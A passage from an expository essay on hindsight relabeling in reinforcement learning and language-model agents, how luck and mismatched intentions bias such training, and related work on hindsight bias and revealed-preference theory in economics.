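Here P(goal) is the prior, the probability the observer gave the goal before seeing the run, and P(goal | run) is the posterior, the probability after seeing it.

Suppose an engineer has a set of stored runs and can choose only their labels. The ideal training set would contain each goal in proportion to its prior probability, paired with the runs that a good agent would produce for it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, measures how far the labeled runs are from this ideal. It is the sum of two parts. One depends only on which runs are in the set, so the engineer can't change it. The other depends on the labels, and it is zero exactly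 when the engineer draws each run's label with the probabilities P(goal | run). So the best rule for labeling training data is the same formula as the best guess about what the agent wanted. Eysenbach and colleagues also prove that replacing the original labels this way never increases the divergence.

Hindsight Experience Replay's simplest rule, which always treats the final state as the goal, follows from a reward of 0 for ending at the goal and minus infinity for ending anywhere else. Since e to the power of minus infinity is zero, the state reached gets a posterior probability of one and every other goal gets zero.

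Ana's morning shows what that reward is doing. Suppose she has three possible destinations with one route to each. An observer who knows her habits gives the station a prior of 0.9 and the bakery and the park 0.05 each. Reaching her goal scores 0, and missing it costs some amount c. The normalizing term is 1 + 2e^(−c) for all three destinations, so it cancels. If she ends up at the bakery, the posterior for the bakery is

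0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × e^(−c)).

With a cost of 1, that is 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.349), or about 0.125. Her arrival has made the bakery two and a half times as likely as before, but the station is still far ahead. Other costs give other answers:

| Cost of missing the goal | How often the model expects Ana to miss | Station | Bakery | Park |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 0.900 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 42% | 0.829 | 0.125 | 0.046 |
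| 3 | 9% | 0.461 | 0.514 | 0.026 |
| 5 | 1.3% | 0.108 | 0.887 | 0.006 |
| Infinite | never | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Every row uses the same observation, that Ana reached the bakery one morning, and only the cost changes. The cost expresses how reliably Ana gets where she wants to go. An infinite cost means that she never misses, which assumes that she always has control and always chooses competently. The prior then doesn't matter as long as it isn't zero. The observer would be just as certain about the bakery if its prior had been one in a million, so the certainty comes entirely from the assumed cost. Eysenbach and colleagues say of this reward that "it is rarely the metric of success that we actually care about".

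Observing more mornings doesn't necessarily help. At a cost of 1, five arrivals at the bakery would raise the bakery's posterior to 0.89 if Ana's goal stayed the same and each day's miss was independent. During the roadworks the misses aren't independent, because the same diversion causes all of them, and the observer would become fairly sure of the wrong goal.

The normalizing term cancels in this example, but it matters when some goals are easier than others. Suppose Ana might be out for a stroll, which any of the three endings satisfies. Ending at the bakery then scores 0 for both goals. But the stroll's normalizing term is 3, because all three runs score perfectly, while the bakery's is about 1.74 with a penalty of 1 for ending elsewhere. If the two goals were equally likely beforehand, the bakery now has a probability of 0.63 and the stroll 0.37, since a stroller would have ended up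 somewhere else two times out of three. Without the normalizing term, most runs are assigned to easy goals. Eysenbach and colleagues tested this by adding a constant bonus to one of the tasks of a simulated running robot. When they left out the term, a disproportionate share of the labels went to that task and the resulting policy did badly.

In each of six simulated goal-reaching tasks, the program learned at least as fast from labels drawn from the posterior as from any other labeling method tested. Using the final state as the label worked well on some tasks but worse than using randomly chosen goals on others. *Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proposed a similar method the same year, relabeling runs with an approximate form of inverse reinforcement learning.

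### Two ways to read a relabeled run

The label "bakery" on a run that ended at the bakery can mean either that these steps lead to the bakery or that the agent wanted to get there. The first reading requires little more than control, meaning that the actions, not luck, produced the result. It holds even if the agent misunderstood its options, chose badly, or wasn't pursuing this result. The second reading requires all four premises.

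Most of the researchers who developed relabeling describe it as treating the state reached as if it had been the goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues describe replaying a run "with a different goal than the one the agent was trying to achieve". Ghosh and colleagues reinterpret an action "as though it were collected by an expert agent, just for a different goal". Zhang and Stadie write that the agent "may pretend post hoc" that it intended to reach the states it did.

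Eysenbach and colleagues describe the usual relabelling trick as pretending that a run belongs to another task, but they also write that their method uses inverse reinforcement learning "to infer the agent's intentions". In one of their examples, two runs cross in a small grid, one from A to B and the other from C to D. Their method gives both B and D as "likely intentions" at A. The program trained on these labels learns to reach every goal, whereas with final-state labels it learns to reach only the goals in the top row. The label D makes sense for a single step away from A, because an agent heading for D might take the same step, but it is a strange claim about the whole run from A to B.

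In robot training, the goal usually does not need to be inferred, because the engineers gave it to the program before the run and stored it. Reading the new label as the robot's aim would contradict that record. When the record is missing, the goal does have to be inferred. In another experiment, Eysenbach and colleagues took demonstrations of several tasks, deleted the task names, and inferred them again from the behaviour. Policies trained with the inferred names earned much more reward than policies trained on the demonstrations without names. But the demonstrators were people or well-trained programs carrying out known tasks, so there were independent grounds for assuming that they chose competently.

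### Rewriting instructions for language-model agents

For a robot arm, the new goal is a set of coordinates that the program can read off the final state. When the goal is an instruction in words, something has to write a new instruction. *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (2023) describes its algorithm as the first to apply hindsight relabeling to language models. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) extended the idea to agents that browse websites and call software tools over many steps. These agents often fail, and standard training pipelines discard the failed attempts.

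Ding calls a new request a valid hindsight goal for a run if what the agent observed during the run supports everything the request implies, and if two language models acting as judges are each confident enough that the run carries out the request. Neither condition refers to what the agent was trying to do.

The process has four stages. First, a classifier discards failed runs that crashed or contain major errors, such as invented observations. The second stage lists what each remaining run achieved. In the third, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, writes a request that the run would satisfy, and Qwen2.5-72B, a model from a different developer, checks it. If none of up to three attempts satisfies both judges, the program can still keep one that a single judge scored at 80% of the threshold, which is looser than the definition. The last stage turns the accepted pairs of requests and runs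 into training data. The process kept 2,144 of 3,000 failed runs on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites.

In direct preference optimization, a common way of training language models, the model normally sees one request with two answers and learns to favour the better one. Some of Ding's training data instead pairs one run with two requests, marking the new request as preferred and the original as rejected. Training then raises the probability of the run given the new request relative to its probability given the original. This requires only that the run answers the new request better than the original, although Ding says it encodes the preference that the new request "is the correct goal", which sounds like a claim about the agent.

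To measure the gains, Ding collected runs on 612 WebArena tasks and tested on 200 others. These are the results for the smaller Qwen model, with 7 billion parameters:

| Training data or method | Test tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 8.2% |
| Failed runs with their original requests | 13.9% |
| Successful runs only | 17.8% |
| Failed runs with random new requests | 20.4% |
| Best rival method | 22.4% |
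| AgentHER | 26.5% |

Across four language models and two benchmarks, AgentHER beat training on successes alone by 7.6 to 11.4 percentage points. The models are old, so the figures are useful mainly for comparing methods within the study. Even labeling the failures with random new requests did better than leaving them out. A higher score is therefore poor evidence that the labels are true, let alone that they describe what the agent wanted.

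Three doctoral students checked samples of the accepted labels. They judged 2.9% of the WebArena labels invalid, compared with 5.9% when Ding used only one judge. Given the sample sizes, that is 4 invalid labels out of 137 against 10 out of 169, too few to be sure how much the second judge helps. The confidence threshold made a clearer difference, as 15% of labels were invalid without it. The students did not see the original request. They judged whether the run was a correct and complete demonstration of the new one, so even a perfect score would not show what the agent was trying to do.

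Relabeling a run can hide the agent's mistakes, as one of Ding's own examples shows. A user asked an agent to list all of a software project's open issues that nobody had updated in the last 30 days. The agent found 11 open issues, filtered for those with recent updates, got 8, and reported "8 open issues, all recent, no stale issues found". The three issues missing from the filtered list were apparently the stale ones the user wanted. The run was relabeled with a new request for all open issues with their labels and dates. Both judges accepted it because the first page the agent opened listed all 11. The relabeled run counts as a success, although the agent seems to have missed the stale issues even though it had found them, and its final report gives the wrong number for the new request too.

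The same problem arises with videos of robots that follow spoken or written instructions. In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use a model that can process images to describe what a robot accomplished in a failed run, and treat that description as a new instruction. They warn that such a model will usually produce an instruction even when the robot only moved by accident. This is much the same error people made when they judged that a mechanically pulled finger had pressed a key. Xu and colleagues therefore let the model answer that nothing meaningful happened. They also use a separate query to check whether the run completes the new instruction, and allow "unsure" as an answer. Removing any of these options reduced the gains.

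With the filters in place, the method works well. On a physical robot arm, success at a task rose from 0% to 56% within 160 training runs, compared with 22% for the same training without relabeling. In simulation, Xu and colleagues told a robot to close a microwave, which it could not do at first. One of its failed runs was relabeled "Pull the microwave door open". The robot learned about doors and microwaves from this run, and its success at closing the door rose to 60%. However, the label was a poor account of what the robot had been trying to do, since it was the opposite of the instruction.

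### What the original failure can teach

If Ana sets out for the station but turns left without thinking and arrives at the bakery, she can learn from the relabeled walk that turning left leads to the bakery. She can also learn that it doesn't lead to the station, which will be more useful tomorrow. Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025) object in *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure* that goal-conditioned supervised learning discards this second lesson. They distinguish the agent's original, intended goal from the outcome it achieved and from the relabeled goal. Their method still imitates each run as a way of reaching the relabeled goal, but if the run ended far from the original goal, it also lowers its estimate that those actions lead there.

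The program uses its own runs to learn how far apart two states are. It treats states a few steps apart in the same run as close, and states from distant moments or different runs as far apart. This matters where straight-line distance is misleading, as with two points on opposite sides of a wall.

In a navigation task with an obstacle, Zhang and colleagues trained one program on relabeled goals only, one on original goals only, and one on both. The first got stuck because relabeling turned every failure into a success at some other goal. The second improved slowly because it had few successes to copy. The program that used both did best, and it relied more on the original goals as training went on.

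A second test shows how the error can reinforce itself. Before training, Zhang and colleagues gave each program a bias toward moving right, then trained it to reach goals all over the map. The programs that only imitated relabeled runs kept this bias. Each run that drifted right became a demonstration of how to reach a goal on the right, so imitating it reinforced the drift. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to relabeling, which treats a run as correct for whatever goal it reached, even if its actions were wrong for the original goal. The program that also learned from its original failures overcame the bias almost fully, as did a rival method that uses states from other runs as negative examples.

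The objection applies most directly to pure imitation. Hindsight Experience Replay keeps a copy of each run under its original goal, so the agent can still learn from the evidence of failure. But one of the two versions that Zhang and colleagues tested kept the habit, and the other recovered only partly. They suggest that the first version failed so often under its misaligned policy that its rewards carried little information. AgentHER's preference pairs also keep some of the evidence, because they make the run less likely as a response to the original request, relative to the new one. When Ding left the pairs out and trained only on the new requests, the small Qwen model completed 24.0% of the test tasks instead of 26.5%.

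## Outcomes reached by luck

Ana chose a bus that normally goes to the station, but roadworks diverted it to the bakery. Someone could relabel her trip as a successful journey to the bakery, but anyone who learned from it to take that bus for bread would end up at the station once the roadworks finished. If the agent didn't control the outcome, a relabeled run can mislead even when it is used only to teach how to get somewhere.

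### A jump to a random place

Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, construct a simple case of this error. They add one action to an environment with a limited number of states. The action sends the agent to a random state and freezes it there for the rest of the run. If there are ten states, an agent whose goal is state 7 has a one in ten chance of reaching it by taking this action, and it can't try again if it lands elsewhere.

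Suppose the agent jumps 100 times and lands in each of ten states ten times. Relabeling treats the state each jump reached as its goal, so the data for state 7 contains ten jumps, all successful. The 90 jumps that missed state 7 count as successes for the other states. The relabeled data therefore makes jumping look like a sure way to reach any of the ten states, although it reached each one only 10% of the time.

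Hindsight Experience Replay also trains on the original goals, which reduces the error but doesn't remove it. In Blier and Ollivier's experiments, the program used the original goal 20% of the time and a state from later in the run 80%. With ten equally common goals, the jump would seem to succeed with probability 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.82. Collecting more runs would not change this figure, because the proportions would stay the same.

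An error of this size can change what the program does. Suppose each step of delay reduces the value of arriving by a tenth. A walk that is certain to arrive in three steps is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73 of the value of being there already. The jump takes one step, so its true value is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. But the program calculates its value as 0.9 × 0.82, or about 0.74, so it chooses the jump over the walk.

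Blier and Ollivier prove that this overestimate occurs for every goal and every state from which the agent can still move, as long as the agent explores all states and actions. The program can still prefer walking to jumping. In the example above, it would choose a two-step walk that is certain to reach the goal, which is worth 0.81. In their simulations, however, the program trained on relabeled runs learned to jump every time and failed at the task. A program that used only the original goals learned to reach them.

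*USHER* (Schramm, Granados and colleagues, 2022) calls the problem a survivorship bias and gives a more realistic example. A robot can take a short path across a square that has a 75% chance of stopping it, or a longer, safe path. When the robot gets stuck, it never reaches the states beyond the square, so relabeling never gives that run a goal there. The relabeled runs that lead past the square therefore include only those in which the robot got through. The program trained on the relabeled runs took the short path, and in a simulated traffic task it learned to run red lights.

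An agent's decision to jump may be evidence about its goal, since it might jump only if the goal is too far away to walk to. But chance then picks the landing place regardless of the goal, so the landing place adds no evidence about the goal. If state 7 had a probability of 0.1 of being the goal given that the agent jumped, it still has a probability of 0.1 after the agent lands there. Treating the state reached as the goal raises that probability to 1.

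### When relabeling is unbiased

Blier and Ollivier also prove that relabeling is unbiased in a deterministic environment where the agent can reach every target from every starting state and tries every action. If the number of states is also finite, the program's estimates can settle only at the true values.

A label taken from later in a run contains information about what happened after the action. If the label on a jump is "state 7", we know where the jump landed. But when the current state and the action allow only one result, the label adds no information about what comes next. Many simulated robotics tasks are deterministic in this way, which helps explain why relabeling works so well on them.

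The theorem covers only what actions lead to, such as Ana's left turn leading to the bakery, and not what the agent wanted.

The method can also work despite a little randomness. In another of Blier and Ollivier's simulations, every move was slightly noisy and the goal had six dimensions. The program with relabeling learned fastest, while the one that used only the original goals failed because it almost never reached them. Noise is probably less harmful when the agent can correct for it on the next move, which the freeze prevents.

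### Asking for a good result

Some programs sort past runs by how well they went instead of by where they ended. The Decision Transformer, a well-known example, learns to predict an agent's next action from its situation and the return, which is the total reward the run went on to earn. An engineer then requests a high return, and the program does what agents did in past runs that earned that much. This treats every high-scoring run as an example of good judgement, including runs that scored high by luck.

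In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) use a three-option game to show what goes wrong. One option always pays 1, and the other two are gambles that lose on average. One of the gambles pays 1 half the time, but its losses the other half bring its average down to −2.5.

Suppose an agent chose at random in 600 past runs, taking each option 200 times. The safe option paid 1 in all 200 of its runs, and the gamble just described paid 1 in 100 of its runs. The other gamble never paid exactly 1. So 300 runs had a return of 1, and in a third of them the agent had gambled. A program that imitates these runs will gamble a third of the time, and its average return will be

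(1/3 × −2.5) + (2/3 × 1) ≈ −0.17.

The engineer asked for a return of 1 and got a loss, although one option guarantees 1. The 100 runs in which the same gamble lost have a different return, so they don't affect what the program does when someone asks for 1. The proportions would be the same with six million runs instead of 600.

Paster and colleagues prove when a program trained this way can reliably achieve a goal, assuming that it has unlimited data and remembers the whole run so far. Knowing that a past run reached the goal must tell us nothing extra about how chance fell. At every point in the run, this must hold:

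P(next state | everything so far) = P(next state | everything so far, and the run reached the goal).

"Everything so far" includes the action the agent just took. The gamble fails this test because it pays 1 half the time in general, but every time in the runs that returned 1. Ana's bus ride also fails. The bus normally goes to the station, but once we know it took her to the bakery, we know something diverted it.

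The proposed remedy, a method called ESPER, is to request an average return instead of the result of a single run. ESPER sorts past runs into clusters so that a run's cluster helps predict what the agent does, but not how the environment responds. In the gambling game, runs that took the same gamble share a cluster, whether they won or lost. ESPER then labels each run with its cluster's average return. All 200 runs of the gamble are labeled −2.5, so only the safe option matches a request for 1.

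Paster and colleagues tested this on the gambling game and two others, in which the best possible average is also 1:

| Game | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-Learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

In Connect Four, the opponent played perfectly except that it sometimes failed to block the rightmost column. Half of the training games came from a strong player, and half from one that only dropped pieces into that column, relying on the opponent not to block it. Both players won some games, so a win was weak evidence of skill. In 2048, a puzzle in which new tiles appear at random, the program had to build a tile worth 128. The Decision Transformer did no better there when trained on twenty times as much data.

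The Decision Transformer's score in Connect Four is uncertain. Paster and colleagues list it as 0.80 but write elsewhere in the paper that the method could not average more than 0.2, and a version with a simpler network scored 0.24. ESPER scores higher than all of these figures, but it needs a fairly accurate model of how the environment responds. Otherwise, it can't detect whether a cluster contains information about luck.

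### Other corrections for chance

Schramm and colleagues keep relabeling but give lucky runs less weight. They show that relabeling multiplies the apparent probability of each next state by a factor that a program can estimate: the chance of picking this goal as the label given that next state, divided by the chance of picking it before the step. For a jump that lands on state 7, the factor is 1 ÷ 0.1, so such landings are ten times too common in the relabeled data. Dividing by ten isn't enough, because the relabeled data contains no misses to account for the remaining probability, so they also add some runs with labels drawn at random.

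Suppose the file for state 7 now contains ten jumps relabeled in hindsight and ten with randomly drawn labels. All ten relabeled jumps landed on state 7, and so did one of the randomly labeled jumps, which makes 11 hits and 9 misses. The method gives each hit a weight of 2/11 and each miss a weight of 2. The weighted hits then total 2 out of 20, which is the correct rate of one in ten.

To calculate these weights, the program must estimate the chance of reaching each goal from each state. It learns this from the same runs, but needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations. The mathematics also assumes that the current state includes everything relevant to what happens next. One simulation broke this assumption. A robot threw a ball at a target, and each run had a 50% chance of wind, which stayed the same throughout the run. The corrected program still succeeded 75% of the time, compared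 with 55% for ordinary relabeling. On a physical robot with a blocked path, it reached six goals out of ten instead of four, but ten trials are too few to show much. On deterministic tasks, the two methods did equally well.

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, object that ESPER can mix up two very different behaviors that have the same average return. They also found an error in Paster and colleagues' original proof, which left out the requirement that the program remember the whole run. Their method replaces the return with a learned summary of how the run went. Training removes from this summary any information about later rewards and states that could not be obtained from the run so far and the latest action. To act, the program compares many possible summaries and follows the one with the highest estimated average return.

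In Yang and colleagues' main example, an agent can choose between a 1% chance of a return of 100 and a guaranteed return of 10. A program set to match the highest return on record will take the gamble, which returns only 1 on average. Yang and colleagues prove that their method avoids this mismatch between predicted and actual returns. The proof assumes that the stored runs reflect the true odds and that the networks learn without error, but neither assumption holds exactly in practice.

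*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different weakness of these programs. At every step, its method sets the program's target to the highest future return on record from the current state, so that the program can combine the best parts of different runs. The analysis covers environments with chance, but it measures how close the program gets to a policy that imitates the best return on record, which may have been lucky. Given the choice between the 1% chance of 100 and the certain 10, this method would also set the target to 100.

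In another of Yang and colleagues' tests, a slot machine has a good arm that pays 90% of the time and a bad arm that pays 10% of the time. In 1,000 past runs, the agent pulled the good arm 100 times and won 90 times, and pulled the bad arm 900 times and also won 90 times. The successes are split evenly between the arms, so they can't be used to tell which arm is better. A program that imitates them will pull each arm half the time and win half the time, when it could have won 90% of the time by always pulling the good arm.

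An observer can recover the difference between the arms by also looking at how often the agent pulled each one across all runs, including the failures. The good arm's share rises from 10% of all runs to 50% of the successes, a factor of 5, while the bad arm's share falls from 90% to 50%, a factor of 5/9. The first factor is nine times the second, which matches the good arm being nine times as likely to succeed.

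*RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) applies a similar comparison to language-model agents. After a run, the model scores how likely each of its actions was, first given only the information it had at the time and then given the final outcome as well. Actions that score higher with the outcome included get more of the credit for a success. A small model trained this way completed 96% of tasks in a simulated household and 79% in a simulated online shop. Both results were over five percentage points higher than those of an earlier method that compares only rewards.

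However, these scores come from the model's judgement, not from counting runs. If the model's input shows that a gamble paid off, it may rate the gamble as more sensible for that reason alone. Chakrabarti and Indurthi accept that their scores measure relevance to the outcome rather than causal contribution. Their method compares each action with actions taken from the same state in other runs, including failed ones, which should reduce this effect.

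### Whether the agent would have done the same

A relabeled run can also mislead when luck plays no part. If the roadworks were permanent, the bus would reliably take Ana to the bakery, but she would probably have walked if she had wanted to go there.

Lanka and Wu (2018), in *ARCHER*, object that relabeling assumes the agent would have chosen the same actions if it had been pursuing the new goal. To compensate, they make the rewards for relabeled runs more favourable than those for real ones, which pushes the agent toward the actions taken in those relabeled runs. This helped the agent learn from fewer runs in two simulated robot-arm tasks. But it doesn't correct for luck, and it would make the random jump look even better.

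Whether this mismatch matters depends on what the program learns from the run. Q-learning is off-policy, so it can learn from actions that the agent chose for another goal. Blier and Ollivier's theorem for deterministic environments can therefore hold despite the mismatch. But a program that imitates relabeled runs copies the agent's actions, even though the agent may have chosen them for another goal.

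*Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) shows that this kind of imitation amounts to two steps. The program first averages the actions the agent took in a given state, whatever its goal was at the time. It then favours the actions that more often led to the goal it is now given. The second step improves the policy, but the first can worsen it by more. In the paper's example, with a single state and two equally common tasks, training made the program about 13% worse. The paper also proves that repeating the process can make the program worse each time. Its correction starts from what the agent did when it was actually pursuing each goal, so it needs a record of the original goals.

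A mismatch between how an agent acted and the outcome it reached is useful evidence about its goal. If Ana took a bus to a bakery twenty minutes' walk away, that would be some reason to doubt that the bakery was her goal, even if the bus always stopped there.

### How people judge lucky outcomes

Blier and Ollivier compare the error in relabeling to hindsight bias, which is people's tendency to think that an outcome was more predictable than it was once they know it happened. In a 1975 study, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had about 100 people read a short account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. They then estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group did not learn how the war ended, while four other groups each read that a different outcome had occurred. These are the average estimates:

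| Outcome | Group told no outcome | Group told this outcome |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Part of this shift could be reasonable, because an outcome is evidence about the odds for someone who doesn't know them. For example, seeing a bus pull up at the bakery is some evidence that it often stops there. In a second experiment, Fischhoff therefore asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. They still rated that outcome as more likely than people who really didn't know it did.

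Later studies have also found hindsight bias. In 2004, Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. In 2021, Jieying Chen, Gilad Feldman and colleagues repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of about 0.6. When people infer an agent's goals, this bias can make it seem obvious in retrospect that an action would lead to an outcome, and so make two premises look true, that the agent controlled the outcome and that it knew the outcome was coming.

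Outcome bias is the related error of judging the quality of a decision by how it turned out. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in five experiments in 1988. In the first, 20 students read about medical decisions, including one about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and add about five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decided to operate. The students rated such decisions as better when the patient lived than when he died. Yet they had all the information that the doctor had, so the result gave them no new evidence about whether operating had been sensible.

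In other experiments, people judged decisions about gambling for money. They thought more highly of a gambler's reasoning when the option the gambler had turned down went badly, even though that outcome was also a matter of chance. In the story of the darts novice, by contrast, few people called a single lucky hit intentional. People can evidently discount luck when a story makes the lack of skill obvious, but they don't do so consistently.

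Baron and Hershey's participants mostly agreed, when asked, that outcomes should not affect such ratings. In 2023, Sriraj Aiyer, Gilad Feldman and colleagues replicated the first experiment with 692 people and found an effect of roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation. The effect appeared even among people who said the outcome should be ignored.

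## Reading preferences off choices

Economists who use revealed preference infer what people want from their decisions, most often from what they buy. People largely control their decisions even when the outcome depends partly on luck, as when a gambler places a bet. But they may still misunderstand their options, choose badly, or be aiming at something other than what they chose.

### From one purchase to a ranking

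In 1938, Paul Samuelson criticized the use of *utility*, a number representing how highly a person ranks something, because nobody could observe it. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) describes how he tried to derive economists' claims about demand from purchases alone.

A *bundle* is a list of quantities, one for each good. Suppose a shopper buys bundle B when a different bundle C would have cost the same or less. In Samuelson's terms, she has revealed a preference for B over C. If C would have cost more, her purchase isn't evidence of how she ranks the two, because she may not have been able to afford C. Samuelson's consistency condition, the *weak axiom of revealed preference*, requires that someone who reveals a preference for B over C never buys C when B is affordable.

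The following shopper violates it. She buys only loaves and cakes, and the two prices swap between one week and the next.

| | Cost of 1 loaf and 4 cakes | Cost of 4 loaves and 1 cake |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1: a loaf costs 1, a cake 2 | 9 (bought) | 6 |
| Week 2: a loaf costs 2, a cake 1 | 6 | 9 (bought) |

Each week she paid 9 for one bundle when the other cost 6. If she always prefers having more, no single ranking fits both purchases. In week 1 she could have bought four loaves and a cake, plus three more loaves, for the same 9, so she must have ranked the bundle she bought strictly above four loaves and a cake. By the same reasoning, her week 2 purchase implies the opposite ranking.

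The violation doesn't show which premise failed. Both times she bought four of whichever item cost more, so she may take a high price as a sign of quality. Her tastes may have changed, or she may have had guests. She may also have mixed up the two price tags. If so, she thought each week that she was buying the cheaper bundle, and her purchases are consistent given the prices she had in mind.

The weak axiom compares only two bundles at a time, so it can miss a contradiction that takes three. Here another shopper spends 8 each day on two of the three goods:

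| Prices of a loaf, a cake and a pie | Bought for 8 | Could have bought for 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 loaves, 2 pies | 2 loaves, 2 cakes |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 loaves, 2 cakes | 2 cakes, 2 pies |
| 2, 3, 1 | 2 cakes, 2 pies | 2 loaves, 2 pies |

On each day the remaining bundle would have cost 10, so no two purchases contradict each other, but the three together imply a cycle of preferences. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker proposed the *strong axiom*, which rules out cycles of any length, and showed that it has the same implications for demand as utility theory. Beck points out that this research programme ended up supplying tools for calculating utility, although it was meant to do without it.

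### What Afriat's theorem establishes

Houthakker's result applies to a complete demand function, which specifies what someone would buy at every price and income, but a real record contains a limited number of purchases. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed what condition such a record must meet for some utility function to fit it. The condition, now called the *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, resembles Houthakker's but allows ties. It requires that if a chain of revealed preferences leads from B to C, the shopper never buys C when B costs strictly less.

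Write x_t for the bundle bought on occasion t, and p_t·x_s for what bundle s would have cost at the prices on occasion t. Afriat's theorem states that a record satisfies the axiom exactly when one can find a number U_t and a positive number λ_t for every purchase such that, for every pair of purchases s and t,

U_s ≤ U_t + λ_t × (p_t·x_s − p_t·x_t).

U_t is the utility of the bundle bought on occasion t, and λ_t is the utility of a little more money on that occasion. When such numbers exist, they define a utility function that rises with every good and that each purchase maximises within its budget. For the inconsistent shopper with the loaves and cakes, the inequalities are U_1 ≤ U_2 − 3λ_2 and U_2 ≤ U_1 − 3λ_1. Each utility would have to be lower than the other, so no such numbers exist.

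Now suppose she had bought 5 loaves and 2 cakes in week 1, and 2 loaves and 5 cakes in week 2. Each bundle cost 9, and the other would have cost 12. Setting both utilities to 0 and both λs to 1 satisfies the inequalities, and Afriat's construction gives

utility = the smaller of (loaves + 2 × cakes − 9) and (2 × loaves + cakes − 9).

In week 1, no bundle costing 9 or less makes the first expression greater than 0. The bundle she bought makes it exactly 0, so it is as good as any she could afford. The same holds for week 2 and the second expression.

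This function ranks her two bundles equally. But U_1 = 0 and U_2 = 1 also satisfy the inequalities, and that function ranks the week 2 bundle higher. Swapping the two numbers reverses the ranking. So the theorem shows that some utility function fits the record, but it doesn't show which one is hers or that she has anything like one in mind.

A longer record of choices doesn't necessarily reveal a person's preferences. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017), in *Preference Identification*, note that work in Afriat's tradition tests whether choices are consistent and does not estimate preferences. They imagine a person who always prefers the larger of two numbers and an experimenter who offers pairs of fractions between 0 and 1. After any finite number of choices, the record still fits a preference that ranks 0 above 1. Only the complete infinite list, together with the assumption that the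 preference has no sudden jumps, rules out that preference. Chambers and colleagues show that estimates do approach the true preference in many settings if the experimenter assumes in advance that the person likes more of certain things. That is an assumption about the person's goals, although often a mild one.

### How easy the test is to pass

Suppose a shopper spends 9 a week on loaves and cakes at the prices above, but picks at random, with every combination that uses up the money equally likely. In week 1 she could buy anything from 0 to 9 loaves. She could also have afforded that purchase in week 2 only if it included 3 loaves or fewer, which happens a third of the time. Likewise, she could have afforded her week 2 purchase in week 1 a third of the time. She violates the axiom only if both happen, so she passes eight times out of nine even though her choices reflect no preference.

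In 1962 Gary Becker pointed out that the average demand of these random shoppers moves toward whatever has become cheaper, as the theory of rational demand predicts, simply because prices limit what people can buy. On average, they buy 4.5 loaves and 2.25 cakes in week 1, and the reverse in week 2. In 1987 Stephen Bronars used Becker's random shoppers to measure how demanding a test is. Passing is informative if random shoppers would usually fail on the same budgets, but nobody can fail if income rises so fast that each budget includes everything in the one before.

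Someone who makes the same error every time also passes a test of consistency. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, imagine a person whose happiness we could measure perfectly and who always picks the option that brings the least of it, perhaps because of a mental problem or a bad rule of thumb. The ranking these choices reveal is the exact opposite of what the person desires.

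Rubinstein and Salant describe an employer who receives candidates' files in alphabetical order and takes the top one without reading it. The employer seems to prefer candidate A to candidate B, and would presumably also seem to prefer B to C. An observer could shuffle the pile to show that the choice depends on the order of the files, but only if that order was recorded. Rubinstein and Salant argue that economists should use such information when they have it, instead of recording only the options and the choice.

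### Consistent totals from inconsistent people

Economists often have only aggregate data, such as the share of diners who ordered each dish. They then usually test whether some mixture of people with consistent preferences could have produced these shares. Caliari and Petri (2024), in *Irrational Random Utility Models*, show that a population can sometimes pass this test even if nobody in it has consistent preferences.

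In their example, nobody ever orders frogs' legs, but some diners order differently when frogs' legs are on the menu:

| Diner | Chicken or steak | Chicken, steak or frogs' legs |
|---|---|---|
| Always prefers chicken | Chicken | Chicken |
| Always prefers steak | Steak | Steak |
| Switches to steak | Chicken | Steak |
| Switches to chicken | Steak | Chicken |

If half the diners always prefer chicken and half always prefer steak, each dish gets half the orders on each menu. The shares are the same if half the diners switch from chicken to steak between menus and the other half switch from steak to chicken.

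Wholly inconsistent diners cannot always produce the same totals as consistent ones. Suppose chicken gets 51% of the orders from both menus. Only 49% of diners ordered steak from the short menu, so at least 2% must have ordered chicken both times, which is consistent. Caliari and Petri prove that a wholly inconsistent population can reproduce the totals of a consistent one if and only if the consistent people's preferences are sufficiently uncorrelated. A partly inconsistent population can do so far more often, including whenever the totals come from the logit model, a standard tool for analysing choices.

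"Inconsistent" here means only that the diner violates a condition the economist Amartya Sen named property α. If you choose something from a menu, you should still choose it when other items are removed. In the story by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa behind the example, the diner has a good reason to violate this condition, because frogs' legs on the menu suggest a skilled kitchen, which makes the steak a safer order.

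### What a choice leaves open

Sen based a general objection on cases like this in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). Someone at a dinner party takes an apple from a bowl of two, but politely leaves the apple when it is the last one. The choices violate property α, yet nothing is wrong with the person's reasoning. Sen argued that choices, unlike statements, can contradict each other only given some view of what the person is trying to do.

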